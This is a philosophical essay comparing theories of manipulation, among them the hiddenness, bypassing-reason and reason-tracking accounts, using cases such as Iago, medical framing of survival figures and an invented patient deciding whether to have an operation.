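# Theories of manipulation that compete with hiddenness: bypassing reason, deviation from norms, and failure to track reasons

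## What a theory of manipulation must explain, and the claim that manipulation is hidden

In moral philosophy, manipulation means getting people to do, think or feel something without relying on honest argument or force. Philosophers agree far more about examples than about a definition. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago poses as a loyal friend, drops hints and plants a handkerchief until Othello believes that his wife has betrayed him, and hardly anyone doubts that Iago manipulates him. For a long time, philosophers discussed manipulation mostly in passing when writing about consent, since medical ethicists widely hold that a patient's consent is not valid if a doctor got it by manipulation. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle connects the recent growth of interest with worries about online platforms and with the debate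 over nudges. Nudges are deliberate, non-coercive changes in how a choice is presented, meant to improve what people choose.

Iago manipulates Othello, but theories differ on what makes his conduct manipulation. One popular answer is that he hides what he is doing. Three rival answers are that he bypasses or subverts Othello's capacity to reason, that he makes Othello's beliefs and emotions fall short of standards Iago himself accepts, and that he chooses his means without caring whether they reveal any reasons to Othello. All four descriptions fit Iago well enough, so we can't use his case to choose between them.

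Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die of it. Suppose a surgeon knows this and mentions only survival, because she believes that talk of death scares people away from operations they have good reason to accept. She does not disclose what she is doing, and she brings her patient's choice closer to what his own reasons support. This kind of influence is a covert correction. Whether it is also manipulation depends on which theory of manipulation is right. The surgeon is the influencer, the person who tries to change what someone does, thinks or feels, and the patient is the target.

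### Between persuasion and coercion

Suppose Tom wants his partner Ruth to clean the house. If he points out that guests are coming on Saturday and that he did the cleaning last time, he is using rational persuasion, because he is offering reasons she can evaluate. If he threatens to change the locks unless she cleans, he is using coercion, because he is constraining her options until the only rational course is the one he wants. He can also tell her, falsely, that her mother is on the way. Ruth then makes a sensible decision to clean, based on a visit that Tom made up. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines persuasion and coercion in these terms and gives the invented visit as an example of manipulation.

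Lying is an easy case of manipulation, but people also use the word for many other tactics. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry opens with Irving, who has failed to convince Tonya by argument and does not want to use force. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of the choice he favours, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, point to her friends' disapproval, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. People call all of these tactics manipulative, though some work by trickery and others by pressure. A theory of manipulation has to explain why they all count as manipulation, or why some of them do not.

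Some influence that falls between persuasion and coercion is innocent, so manipulation can't be defined as whatever lies between the two. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview coerces nobody and gives the interviewer almost no rational basis for a view of what the candidate is like on other days, yet it would be odd to accuse the candidate of manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that this negative definition presupposes a clear account of coercion and persuasion, which philosophers do not have. They call the task of distinguishing manipulation from related kinds of influence the demarcation problem.

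### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Noggle separates two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative and what makes them so. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why. We can answer the first without settling the second. This matters for covert corrections because, unless manipulation is always wrong, the surgeon could have done right and still have manipulated her patient.

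Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. In one of Noggle's examples, Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an FBI interrogator, manipulates her into revealing where it is. Someone who thinks Irving acts wrongly, all things considered, needs a rule against manipulation as strict as Kant's rule against lying. A milder position is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect, which other considerations may outweigh. On that position, Irving still has a reason to look for another way of finding the bomb, and he should take it if one is available. An even milder position is that manipulation is only presumptively wrong, so that in some cases, such as misdirection in a sport, nothing counts against it.

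The philosopher Allen Wood objects to settling both questions together by making wrongness part of the definition of manipulation, as "murder" means wrongful killing. He argues that when people call a practice wrong because it is manipulative, they take themselves to be giving a reason. If "manipulative" already meant "wrongful", they would be repeating the complaint. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, likewise warn against moving straight from "manipulative" to "immoral". The theories of manipulation considered here are mostly answers to the identification question, and if any of them implies that the surgeon manipulates, it is still an open question whether she should have spoken differently.

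Definitions of this kind usually take the form of conditions. A condition is necessary for manipulation if there is no manipulation without it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is manipulation. One clear case of manipulation that lacks the condition shows that it is not necessary, and one clear case that meets it but is not manipulation shows that it is not sufficient. For example, harm to the target does not seem necessary, because some nudges seem manipulative although they benefit the people they steer. Harm is not sufficient either, because coercion, which is not manipulation, usually harms its target too.

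A weakness of the method is that a case only has force for someone who shares the intuition about it. Intuitions may vary between cultures, and philosophers' intuitions may be peculiar to philosophers. The concept may also be too loose for this treatment. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is associated with many features, including deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, none of which is strictly necessary or sufficient. If she is right, every neat definition will eventually run into counterexamples, so a counterexample is less damaging to a theory than it seems. Arguments against a theory should therefore ideally not rest on cases alone.

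### Manipulation as hidden influence

The best-known recent defence of the hiddenness view is by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who write that "manipulation is hidden influence." They call an influence hidden when the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. People overlook many influences that they could spot with a moment's thought, and these do not count as hidden. The influencer also doesn't have to plant a false belief. Deception is one way to influence someone covertly, and others include playing on desires or emotions and using cognitive biases, the unreliable mental shortcuts that lead people to give too much weight to the wording of a question or to what everybody else is doing.

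Susser and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, an influencer has manipulated someone only if the target was unaware of what the influencer was up to. An influencer whose scheme is discovered too early has tried to manipulate and failed.

The idea is older than their paper. In 1978 Joel Rudinow remarked that persuasion and coercion seem open, whereas manipulation seems more mysterious. But his final definition covers both deception and playing on a supposed weakness of the target, and only deception has to be hidden. In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware described manipulation as influence whose workings the target does not know of or does not understand. Alan Strudler proposed in 2005 that it is manipulation to change a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of the chain. He called this characterization "sufficient even though not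 exhaustive", so it allows for other kinds of manipulation.

The paper by Susser and colleagues is inconsistent about whether hiddenness is sufficient for manipulation or only necessary. Read literally, its short formula equates manipulation with hidden influence, which would make hiddenness sufficient. They then give a fuller definition, on which to manipulate people is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". These vulnerabilities include common biases and also the fears, hopes and money troubles of a particular person. When they discuss the harm of manipulation, they drop exploitation and define manipulation as intentional influence without the target's awareness. Exploitation looks like an extra condition, because when they ask which nudges are manipulative, they test both whether the nudge is hidden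 and whether it exploits vulnerabilities or tries to rectify them. This makes it harder to reconcile the definitions by treating exploitation as the usual method of hiding an influence, though Susser and colleagues do remark that influencers often hide what they do by using people's biases. The philosopher Michael Klenk, the view's most persistent critic, calls the view the covertness thesis. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he takes its defenders to be offering only a necessary condition, with further conditions still to come.

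If hidden influence is sufficient for manipulation, the surgeon manipulates her patient, regardless of the good she does him. If hiddenness is only necessary, the view does not settle her case. Her choice of words meets one requirement for manipulation, but many influences that are not manipulation may meet it too.

The fuller definition is harder to apply. The surgeon uses her patient's susceptibility to wording, which sounds like exploiting a vulnerability, but she uses it to cancel an error that the same susceptibility would otherwise cause, which sounds like rectifying one. Susser and colleagues' remarks on other examples suggest that they would class her as a manipulator. They judge that nutrition labels are not manipulative, because the labels prompt people to slow down and reflect, but that a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level is "plausibly manipulative", because it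 makes use of a bias and is meant to work outside the customer's awareness. They also insist that manipulation harms people even when it leads them toward their own ends. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad, they suggest, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. The harm is to the process of deciding, and a good outcome may outweigh it but does not remove it. These remarks do not follow from the claim that manipulation has to be hidden.

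### What speaks for the view

Much of the hiddenness view's appeal comes from how people react afterwards. A person who gave in to a threat resents it but knows why he gave in, whereas a person who learns that a friend steered him for months is likely to feel that he did not understand his own motives at the time. Susser and colleagues say that such people feel "played", like puppets, and the hiddenness view explains why. The view also ties manipulation to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions for reasons one recognizes and endorses, because people cannot reflect on an influence they do not know is there. It handles a wide range of examples well, including misdirection, gaslighting (making people distrust their own judgment) and framing effects, in which the wording of the same facts changes what people choose.

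Klenk rejects the hiddenness view, but he thinks its greatest merit is that it separates manipulation from coercion. People who give in to manipulation are still acting, though with diminished control, whereas people who give in to coercion have lost much or all of their agency, which is why others at least partly excuse them. When an influence is open, the target goes along with it either willingly or unwillingly. If the target is willing, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence, and if the target is unwilling, the influence is coercion. Neither case would count as manipulation. Klenk calls this the demarcation dilemma. The hiddenness view avoids it because, on that view, open influence is never manipulation, and a target who does not know about the influence neither accepts it nor yields to it.

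The dilemma is weaker than it first appears. A target can be unwilling without being coerced. A parent who finally buys a nagging teenager a phone does so unwillingly, but this is not coercion in Susser and colleagues' sense, because refusing was a rational option throughout. A target can also go along with something willingly and still have a complaint against the person who arranged it. This leaves room for open manipulation, and the hiddenness view is one of several ways to draw the boundary. Klenk defines manipulation so broadly that coercion may count as one form of it.

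### Manipulation in plain sight

Nagging is also the simplest objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Noggle observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that nagging is hard to miss, and the teenager's purpose is obvious. Adolescents who press a friend to smoke are also open about what they are doing, as are many people who use guilt trips. In one of Anne Barnhill's examples, a father uses guilt to try to get his daughter to give up a holiday in New York. If these are cases of manipulation, then manipulation does not have to be hidden.

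A defender might say that they are not, or are so only in a loose sense. Moti Gorin's case of two colleagues is harder to dismiss. Adams and Wilson are competing for one promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams sets out to make her relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness. At a bad moment Wilson takes a drink, and then more. Her work suffers, and Adams gets the promotion. (Klenk reproduces the case with the two names swapped halfway through, but it is clear who does what.) Most readers will feel that Adams has manipulated her, even though he hid neither his method nor his goal.

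Susser and colleagues suspect that in apparent cases of open manipulation, the influencer is usually trying to tempt or guilt the target covertly and failing to hide it. This may be true of many clumsy guilt trips, but it cannot be true of Adams, who never tries to hide anything. Jongepier and Klenk consider two further replies in defense of the view. One is that open pressure like this is really coercion. But Wilson could have refused every drink without harm to her standing or safety, and Adams took no option away from her. The other is that people can be aware of an influence in different ways. Someone absorbed in a first date may know, in a detached way, that the other person is trying to influence them, yet not be aware of it in the moment. Perhaps Wilson, under stress, was not thinking about Adams's plan when she picked up the glass. But on the view's definition, an influence is hidden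 only if the target could not easily have become aware of it, and Wilson needed only to remember what Adams had told her.

A defender's remaining option is to deny that Adams manipulates Wilson and to call the vile thing he does temptation or sabotage. This answer is consistent with the view and is probably the best one available, but other examples make it harder to accept. Klenk describes a marketing specialist named Zaire, an expert in behavioural targeting, who had no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision. Susser and colleagues themselves say that merely notifying people that they are targets of manipulation does not neutralize its effects, and that people would also need to know who is behind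 it, what strategy is in use, and why. Zaire knows more or less all of that, and the advertisements still affect her. Her case weakens Susser and colleagues' main reason for requiring hiddenness, which is that once people know about an influence they can weigh it like any other consideration. It does not prove that the advertisers manipulate her, since repeated exposure might work on someone without amounting to manipulation.

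Another of Klenk's examples, taken from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, is less convincing. In it, Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promise good treatment to African American soldiers who defect. The propagandists know these soldiers will not believe them. They hope that white soldiers will not realize this, or will at least suspect some of their comrades of racism, so that nobody can count on everyone else to stand firm. Distrust spreads, and the army withdraws the African American units. Klenk counts the Americans as fully aware of the scheme. But the scheme relies on some soldiers not knowing what others know, so a defender of the hiddenness view can fairly ask whether it was completely in the open.

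The claim that manipulation is always hidden also fits poorly with some complaints about it. Wood finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that some advertisements manipulate us without deceiving us. If manipulation were hidden by definition, his complaint would be incoherent, like a complaint about a married bachelor. Klenk points out that the complaint makes sense, even if one disagrees with it. The irritation of someone who recognizes a manipulative advertisement at a glance makes sense too.

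### What happens when the target finds out

Klenk also offers an argument that is meant to work without verdicts on cases, since these can differ. If manipulation must be hidden, then an influence that the target uncovers is not manipulation. A car salesman might try to sell a customer a more expensive model by asking what the customer's colleagues would think on seeing it. If the customer sees through this, the hiddenness view implies that the salesman has not manipulated anyone, which Klenk finds implausible for several reasons. Whether an act is manipulation should depend on what the influencer does, not on how alert the target is. On the hiddenness view it can even depend on luck, since a chance discovery would mean that there was no manipulation. If targets can prevent manipulation by noticing it, they would also seem to have a duty to notice, and those who fail would share the blame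 for what others do to them. Finally, governments might find it convenient to conclude that they should teach the public to be more watchful and leave the manipulators alone.

The argument's central claim, about what should determine whether an act counts as manipulation, conflates two things that ordinary language distinguishes. Calling the salesman's conduct manipulative describes what he did, whereas saying that he manipulated the customer means that it worked. Similarly, a liar whom nobody believes has lied but has deceived no one, and whether anyone believes him can be a matter of luck. Susser and colleagues can therefore say that the salesman attempted manipulation and failed, and that his attempt was as bad as any other. Klenk anticipates this type of reply and has some sympathy with it, but he answers that the hiddenness view is about manipulative conduct, so its defenders cannot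 retreat to talking about the effect on the target. However, their remarks about success suggest that their view was always partly about that effect.

The moral and practical worries are weaker. A person can be able to prevent a wrong without having a duty to do so, and someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked does not share the thief's guilt. On policy, Susser and colleagues recommend greater public awareness, but they put limits on collecting personal data first.

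The example is more troublesome for the hiddenness view if the customer sees through the salesman's appeal to pride, feels the pride anyway, and buys the more expensive car because of it. The influence then works as the salesman intended, except that it isn't hidden, so on the hiddenness view it is not manipulation. Distinguishing attempted from successful manipulation no longer helps the view, because the influence succeeded. This version shows more than Klenk's does, but it again relies on intuition, which his argument was supposed to avoid, because it is in effect another case of manipulation in plain sight.

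### The unnoticed nurse

Those objections concern whether hiddenness is necessary for manipulation. Klenk also gives a brief example against the idea that it is sufficient, which he leaves in a footnote because he does not think the view's defenders are committed to sufficiency. Suppose a nurse assists at an operation on you. The nurse affects you without your noticing, but only because your attention is elsewhere or you are unconscious. The nurse is not hiding anything, and is not manipulating anyone.

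The example refutes the short formula if it is read literally. It does not refute the fuller definition, because the nurse does not intend to keep anything from you and does not exploit a weakness in how you decide. Arguably, the nurse does not influence any of your decisions. A test of the fuller definition would need an influencer who deliberately keeps quiet and exploits a bias, yet does not seem to manipulate. The surgeon who mentions only survival may be such an influencer, or she may be a manipulator with good intentions, and the nurse example does not help decide which.

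### Falling back to attempted hiding

Defenders of the hiddenness view can respond to the argument from discovery by weakening their claim. On the weaker view, manipulation is influence that the influencer tries to hide, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The car salesman then manipulates, or at least acts manipulatively, even if the customer sees through him.

Klenk thinks this fallback is not really open to Susser and colleagues because they explicitly reject it, but their text is more equivocal. They reserve "manipulating", strictly used, for attempts that stay hidden. But in the same paragraph they write that "it is the attempted covertness that is central to manipulation". The two remarks fit together most naturally if an attempt to hide makes a strategy manipulative and staying hidden makes it succeed.

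The greater difficulty is that the fallback loses advantages of the original view. As Klenk notes, the original view was attractive partly because it made sense of a public worry that people are subject to more and more influences they cannot see, and so to more manipulation. If only the attempt to hide matters, the number of influences people fail to see is no longer direct evidence of how much manipulation there is. The fallback also loses the explanation of why people feel played, at least for those who saw through the attempt from the start. The demarcation dilemma returns as well, because a target who spots a clumsy attempt at hiding and then does what the influencer wants does so either willingly or unwillingly, just as if the influencer had been open from the beginning.

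The fallback also fails to handle the strongest counterexamples, because neither Adams, in his dealings with Wilson, nor the teenager who wants a phone tries to hide anything. Some philosophers instead require only that the influencer's real intention be hidden, but Adams announces his intention.

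## What makes a covert correction respectful of reasons

When the surgeon mentions only survival, her patient hears every word, knows who is speaking, and can probably guess that she favours the operation. But he does not know that her wording affects his choice, or that she picked it for this effect. People also call an influence covert when it hides other things. The idea of respecting someone's reasons is just as loose, since an influence can ignore people's reasons and still lead them to the choice those reasons support. The rival theories differ over which of these things matters, so we need to describe covert corrections more exactly before any theory can classify them.

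### What an influencer can hide

De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, sort the facts about a nudge into three groups. When a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, the environmental fact is the food's position, which every customer can see. The effect fact is that this position influences what people pick. The nudger fact is that somebody put the food there in order to influence them. A customer can know where the food is without knowing that its position affects people's choices, and can know both without suspecting that somebody put it there for that reason.

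The nudger fact combines an act with an intention, and an influencer can hide either. Someone who clears a room before a guest arrives hides the act. Someone who recommends a restaurant without mentioning that he owns it acts openly but hides part of his intention. An influencer can also hide who he is, as when a hospital's leaflet of accurate survival figures seems to come from former patients. In *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, the behavioural researcher Pelle Hansen defines a nudge as non-transparent if the people nudged cannot reconstruct who designed it, the intention behind it or the means it uses.

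The mechanism, or how the influence works on the target, is often the hardest part to detect. Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, point out that people can notice some nudges beforehand, such as traffic-light labels on food, and others only after they have worked, such as fake potholes painted on a road to slow drivers down. They put framing effects in a further group, which only people trained to spot them can detect. General announcements do not help people much in detecting framing effects. If a hospital published a policy of choosing its words for their effect, a patient who had read it could still miss the effect of a particular sentence.

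Whether an influencer discloses an influence is also separate from whether the target notices it. De Marco and Douglas remark that nobody would need to explain the cafeteria to Cass Sunstein, who helped to invent the idea of nudging. Most people are less alert. Douglas's *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* cites an experiment in which only 3 of 91 participants correctly identified the food-placement nudge used on them. A covert correction only has to be undisclosed, which is a weaker condition than hiddenness in Susser and colleagues' sense, because a target may easily recognize an undisclosed influence. The hiddenness view therefore covers some covert corrections but not others.

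### Three ways to respect someone's reasons

A justifying reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of a belief or an act, rather than one that merely moves the person. A high survival rate is a justifying reason to have an operation. Soothing music in the waiting room may move a patient to agree to the operation, but it does not count in favour of having it.

An influence can respect reasons in its result, by leading the target to believe, feel or choose what those reasons support. How it does this makes no difference, so a knock on the head that happened to cure a superstition would qualify. We also have to say which reasons count. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle mentions objective, subjective, moral and prudential notions of reason, among others, and these can conflict. For a patient deciding about her own treatment, a sensible standard is the best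 available evidence about the treatment together with what she wants from it.

An influence can also respect reasons in how it changes the target's mind, if she changes it because she grasps a reason and responds to it. Her belief must do more than happen to match the facts, as one of Douglas's examples shows. A woman takes every shop receipt she finds on the ground as a hint that she should visit the shop. Occasionally someone really has dropped a receipt as a hint. She is then right, but she has not recognized the hint, because she would have thought the same about any receipt. Douglas is asking whether people recognize the recommendations that nudges supposedly convey, but the same point applies to reasons. A rough test is to keep the influencer's technique fixed and imagine different facts. If the target would still have reached the same view, her grasp of the facts did not produce it.

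Lastly, the influencer can respect the target's reasons by choosing a method because it will reveal those reasons to her. This depends on what guided his choice, so it can be missing even when the target reasons perfectly well. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them, and that this raises a separate worry, since the designers of a nudge can use people's good reasoning to achieve their own ends. Even a well-chosen method can lead to a bad result, because a sincere adviser may offer evidence that turns out to be misleading, and a careful patient may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

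### An illustration: Dana and the operation

In this invented example, Dana needs an operation that 10 in 100 patients do not survive. Given what her illness will do to her without it and what she wants from the years ahead, she has good reason to accept any risk below 20 in 100, and she would say so herself. Then she reads an accurate newspaper story about one woman who died, which leads her to put the risk at 30 in 100, and she decides to refuse. Her adviser brings her estimate down to 10 in 100 without telling her he is doing so, and she consents. He could do this in several ways, and in one version of the example he steps in only after she has decided well.

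In the first version, *reordered evidence*, Dana asks him for something to read, and he gives her the hospital's figures and the newspaper story. He puts the figures on top because he knows that people who start with a vivid story tend not to take in the numbers that follow. She weighs both and concludes that the risk is about 10 in 100. Her conclusion fits her reasons, she reaches it by grasping them, and he chose the order so that she would. The order is not itself a reason, and it did make a difference, but only to whether she took the figures in. If they had shown 40 deaths in 100, reading them in the same order would have led her to refuse.

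In *counter-framing*, Dana already knows that 10 in 100 die, but since reading the story she pictures the dead woman whenever she hears the number, and it feels more like 30. The adviser says "90% survive" to cancel her fear. She relaxes and lowers her estimate. (If the figure were new to her, much of the change would come from the information itself.) The result fits her reasons, but only part of the change comes from her understanding of them. She understands the sentence, and it states a real reason, but the cheerful wording makes the decisive difference. If only 70% survived, "70% survive" would have pushed her the same way, towards an operation she ought to refuse. The adviser also cares about her reasons when he decides which way to influence her, but he picks the words because they soothe. Douglas distinguishes the complaint that an influence works through an irrational process from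 the complaint that it leaves the person less rational than she would otherwise have been. Counter-framing is open to the first complaint, but the second is harder to support because fear was already distorting her judgment.

In *direct change*, Dana has seen no figures. The adviser calms her through pace and tone, which she does not notice, because he knows that her estimate falls as her fear does. He stops when it reaches 10 in 100. Her estimate is now accurate, but she has no better grounds for it than before, and the same amount of soothing would have brought her to 10 whatever the real risk was. The figures guide the outcome only through the adviser, since he alone knows them. He chose the technique because it works, and it gives her no information about the risk. If Dana had read the figures earlier, and calm merely allowed her to use them, the case would be much closer to reordered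 evidence.

In a similar example from Douglas, the staff of a chilly prison cafeteria spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the air so that the prisoners will drink enough water. The spray improves the prisoners' choices but doesn't seem to give them any reason to make those choices. Douglas stipulates that the prisoners know about the spray and why the staff use it, so secrecy can't explain anything troubling about it.

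In *removed temptation*, Dana has weighed the true figures and consented. On the morning of the operation, the adviser finds the newspaper story in the waiting room. He knows that rereading it would make her waver, so he takes it away before she arrives. She keeps to the choice her reasons support. That choice rests on her grasp of those reasons, but his influence does not work through that grasp, and he did not remove the paper in order to reveal anything. She has already taken into account everything in the story. If it reported that the hospital's results had recently got worse, he would be hiding a reason from her. Noggle describes a similar case. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Noggle stipulates that the tactic is manipulative, whereas in Dana's case that is the question to be settled.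 Other similar cases are innocent. In Ivanković and Engelen's example, a host openly puts the crisps in a far corner for a friend who wants to eat healthily.

In *indifferent adviser*, everything Dana reads and thinks is the same as in *reordered evidence*, but the adviser earns a fee if she consents. He shows her true figures only because they are the most persuasive, and would have shown her false ones if they had worked better. The result fits her reasons and she gets there by grasping them, but he did not choose his method because it would reveal them. His willingness to use false figures shows this, whereas the fee alone would not, because a paid adviser may still insist on showing patients the truth.

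Dana knows who her adviser is in all five versions. They differ in what else she knows.

| Version | What he hides | Does the result fit her reasons? | Does the change run through her grasp of them? | Did he choose the method because it reveals them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered evidence | Mechanism and intention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counter-framing | Mechanism and intention | Yes | In part | No |
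| Direct change | Act, mechanism and intention | Yes | No | No |
| Removed temptation | Act, mechanism and intention | Yes | Her decision does, his influence does not | No |
| Indifferent adviser | Mechanism and intention, including his fee | Yes | Yes | No |

### Nudges that offset a bias

Some of this is close to ordinary medical practice. A conference abstract from the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) says physicians can influence patients by how they order the options and by whether they give survival or mortality figures. In *Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives on Nudging in Communication* (2025), one doctor describes aiming for a good result, by offering options built around the patient's values to steer people towards reasonable choices. Another describes improving families' grasp of the facts, saying that nudging helps them understand how the illness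 will probably develop.

In *Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications* (2018), 89 resident physicians and 336 laypeople judged imagined conversations with a patient who had advanced cancer and was choosing between chemotherapy and hospice care. Both groups rated the conversations with a nudge more favourably than those without one, whether or not the patient had started from a mistaken judgment. Two philosophical defences of such influence, however, depend on there being a mistake to correct.

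In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy (2017) defends what he calls nudges to reason, which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. His main example is the choice of messenger. In a study he cites, a correction of myths about President Obama's policies worked on conservatives when it came from a conservative think tank by way of a conservative news channel. When both sources were liberal, the conservatives' attitudes to Obama got worse. A campaigner can therefore look for a messenger the audience will trust. The audience sees who is speaking but may not know why the campaigner picked that speaker, just as people can see evidence without knowing why it was put in a particular order. Levy argues that such nudges appeal to our capacity to reason, because a source's track record and goodwill bear on whether to believe it.

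Levy concedes that a nudge could make people more sensitive to the evidence on a particular occasion and still bypass their reasoning. He imagines a mechanism that evolved to give many false alarms because missing a danger used to be so harmful. An adviser who scared a careless patient into taking a real risk seriously might be using such a mechanism.

The other defence is counter-manipulation, the use of manipulative methods against someone else's manipulation. Wilkinson, in *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, discusses a Californian advertisement in which a glamorous man lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman approaches. The cigarette wilts and she walks away. A voiceover says that researchers now believe cigarettes are a leading cause of impotence. Wilkinson thinks the advertisement could fairly be called manipulative, since it plays on male fears and blurs the difference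 between a leading cause of impotence and a likely outcome of smoking. But tobacco companies had spent years presenting smoking as manly and sexy. The advertisement might jolt smokers into thinking for themselves, or at least into trusting neither side, which Wilkinson calls "de-manipulation". Or it might replace one manipulation with another, by convincing men that smoking is certain to make them impotent. Men who quit for that reason would be doing what they have reason to do, but because of a belief they have no good reason to hold.

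Substitution is harder to defend, but Wilkinson thinks it can be defended. The smokers were already under someone else's control, so they lose no independence and their health improves, provided that de-manipulation was not possible and the campaign's methods are no worse than the industry's. Counter-framing looks similar. "90% survive" might jolt Dana into hearing the figure properly, or it might only set a comforting bias against a frightening one. But the argument for substitution does not apply to her, because nobody used the newspaper story to control her. She made an honest mistake, so she still has the independence that the smokers had lost. Wilkinson recognizes this limit, and contrasts the Californian advertisement with one that uses guilt and selective evidence to promote breast screening, where there is no successful manipulation to counter.

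An adviser can sometimes offset a bias without introducing another. Douglas mentions a distinction between nudges that trigger a mental shortcut and nudges that block a harmful one, such as cooling-off periods. A few days' delay might help Dana get over the story, and her adviser would not need to hide the delay. Philosophers disagree about how well open methods work. Eric Chwang thinks doctors should try to free patients of framing effects. Samuel Director, in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, doubts that they can, because there is little evidence that teaching people about biases removes them, and because a doctor who gives both the survival and the mortality figure still has to give one first. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects the suggestion that educating people is hopeless, and describes teaching laypeople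 and experts to work with absolute risks and simple decision tools. Director's point about order suggests that no presentation is entirely neutral, but an adviser can still explain why he chose the one he did.

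## Manipulation as bypassing or subverting reason

When Dana's adviser soothes her with his tone of voice, her estimate of the risk falls to the right figure, though she has learned nothing about the operation. Many philosophers think manipulation is essentially like this. On the bypassing view, an influence is manipulation only if it goes around the target's capacity to reason or makes that capacity work badly. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) calls this the dominant view in the philosophical literature and argues that it is false.

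The view that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason is attractive because rational persuasion works through the target's reasoning, and manipulation seems to be its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of subliminal advertising. It probably doesn't work as people imagine, but if a message too brief to notice could make people drink Coke, it would clearly be manipulation, and the reason seems to be that they had no chance to think about it. Gorin suspects that people also accept the view because they assume that manipulation is wrong and offering good arguments is not, and conclude that nobody can manipulate anyone by offering good arguments. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can use a blameless method for a bad purpose.

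The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." A mugger's victim can still judge what to do, although the threat has changed what it is sensible to do. A manipulator damages that judgment without changing the options. This gives the bypassing view an answer to Klenk's demarcation dilemma: an open influence that perverted the way people decided can still be manipulative, even if they went along with it willingly.

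### Versions of the view

Writers mean different things when they describe manipulation as bypassing reason. Eric Cave distinguishes people's concerns, which are what they consciously want or care about, from motives that operate outside their awareness. He calls influence through these unconscious motives "motive manipulation." Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Hadley Burroughs wrote in 2012 that a manipulator bypasses a person's capacity for reason either by exploiting non-rational parts of their psychology or by influencing their choices in ways that are not obvious to them.

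Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts words or conduct as manipulative if they fail to engage sufficiently with people's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of his 2025 book on the subject, he describes manipulation as trickery that prevents people from exercising their capacity for deliberation. The newer wording is narrower. A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level may count as manipulative on the 2016 wording, because it does little to engage its customers' powers of reflection, but not on the newer one, because it doesn't prevent anyone from stopping to think and isn't obviously tricking them.

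Barnhill (2016), replying to the 2016 paper, accepts that manipulation sometimes undermines reflection and deliberation, but questions the definition and discusses responses that people appropriately have without deliberating. Falling in love is a plausible example. Someone who stages a chance meeting to make another person fall in love with him may be manipulating her, but not because her love should have come from deliberation.

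Cave allows that manipulation takes forms his account does not cover, and Sunstein's definitions in *Manipulation* (2025) are meant to capture only a set of important cases. Gorin attacks the stronger claim that manipulation necessarily bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. A case of manipulation that did neither would refute that claim, but not Cave's or Sunstein's.

According to Gorin, people's rational capacities enable them to assess and revise their beliefs in line with basic logic, to evaluate their options in light of their beliefs, values and preferences, to adjust all three when they learn something new, and to act on their judgments about what they have most reason to do. Because these capacities include acting on one's judgments, a person who knows what she should do but can't make herself do it has a problem with her rational capacities, even if her thinking is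 flawless.

### How the view relates to hiddenness

People can't deliberate about an influence they don't notice, so a hidden influence bypasses conscious deliberation. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the hiddenness view as one version of the bypassing approach, and Blumenthal-Barby and Burroughs build something like it into their definition. If "reason" means conscious deliberation and "bypassing" it means going unnoticed, the two views are not rivals.

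On other readings of "bypassing", the bypassing and hiddenness views differ about who is a manipulator. When Adams openly tempts his recovering colleague Wilson to drink, he attacks her capacity to act on her own judgment. He can therefore be a manipulator on the bypassing view, but not on the hiddenness view. There may also be hidden influences that don't bypass reason. Suppose an experienced driver slows down for a cyclist before she could say what she saw, and that she saw the cyclist in time only because her passenger had wiped the side window without her noticing. If quick, unreflective recognition is a way of responding to reasons, he has helped her respond to reasons and has not bypassed her reason.

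### Bypassing reason completely

Taken literally, bypassing reason means not engaging the target's rational capacities at all. Gorin's examples come from the debate about free will. In one, by Alfred Mele, a dean who wants Beth, an academic, to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her. They install the attitudes of a driven scholar and erase the values that held her back.

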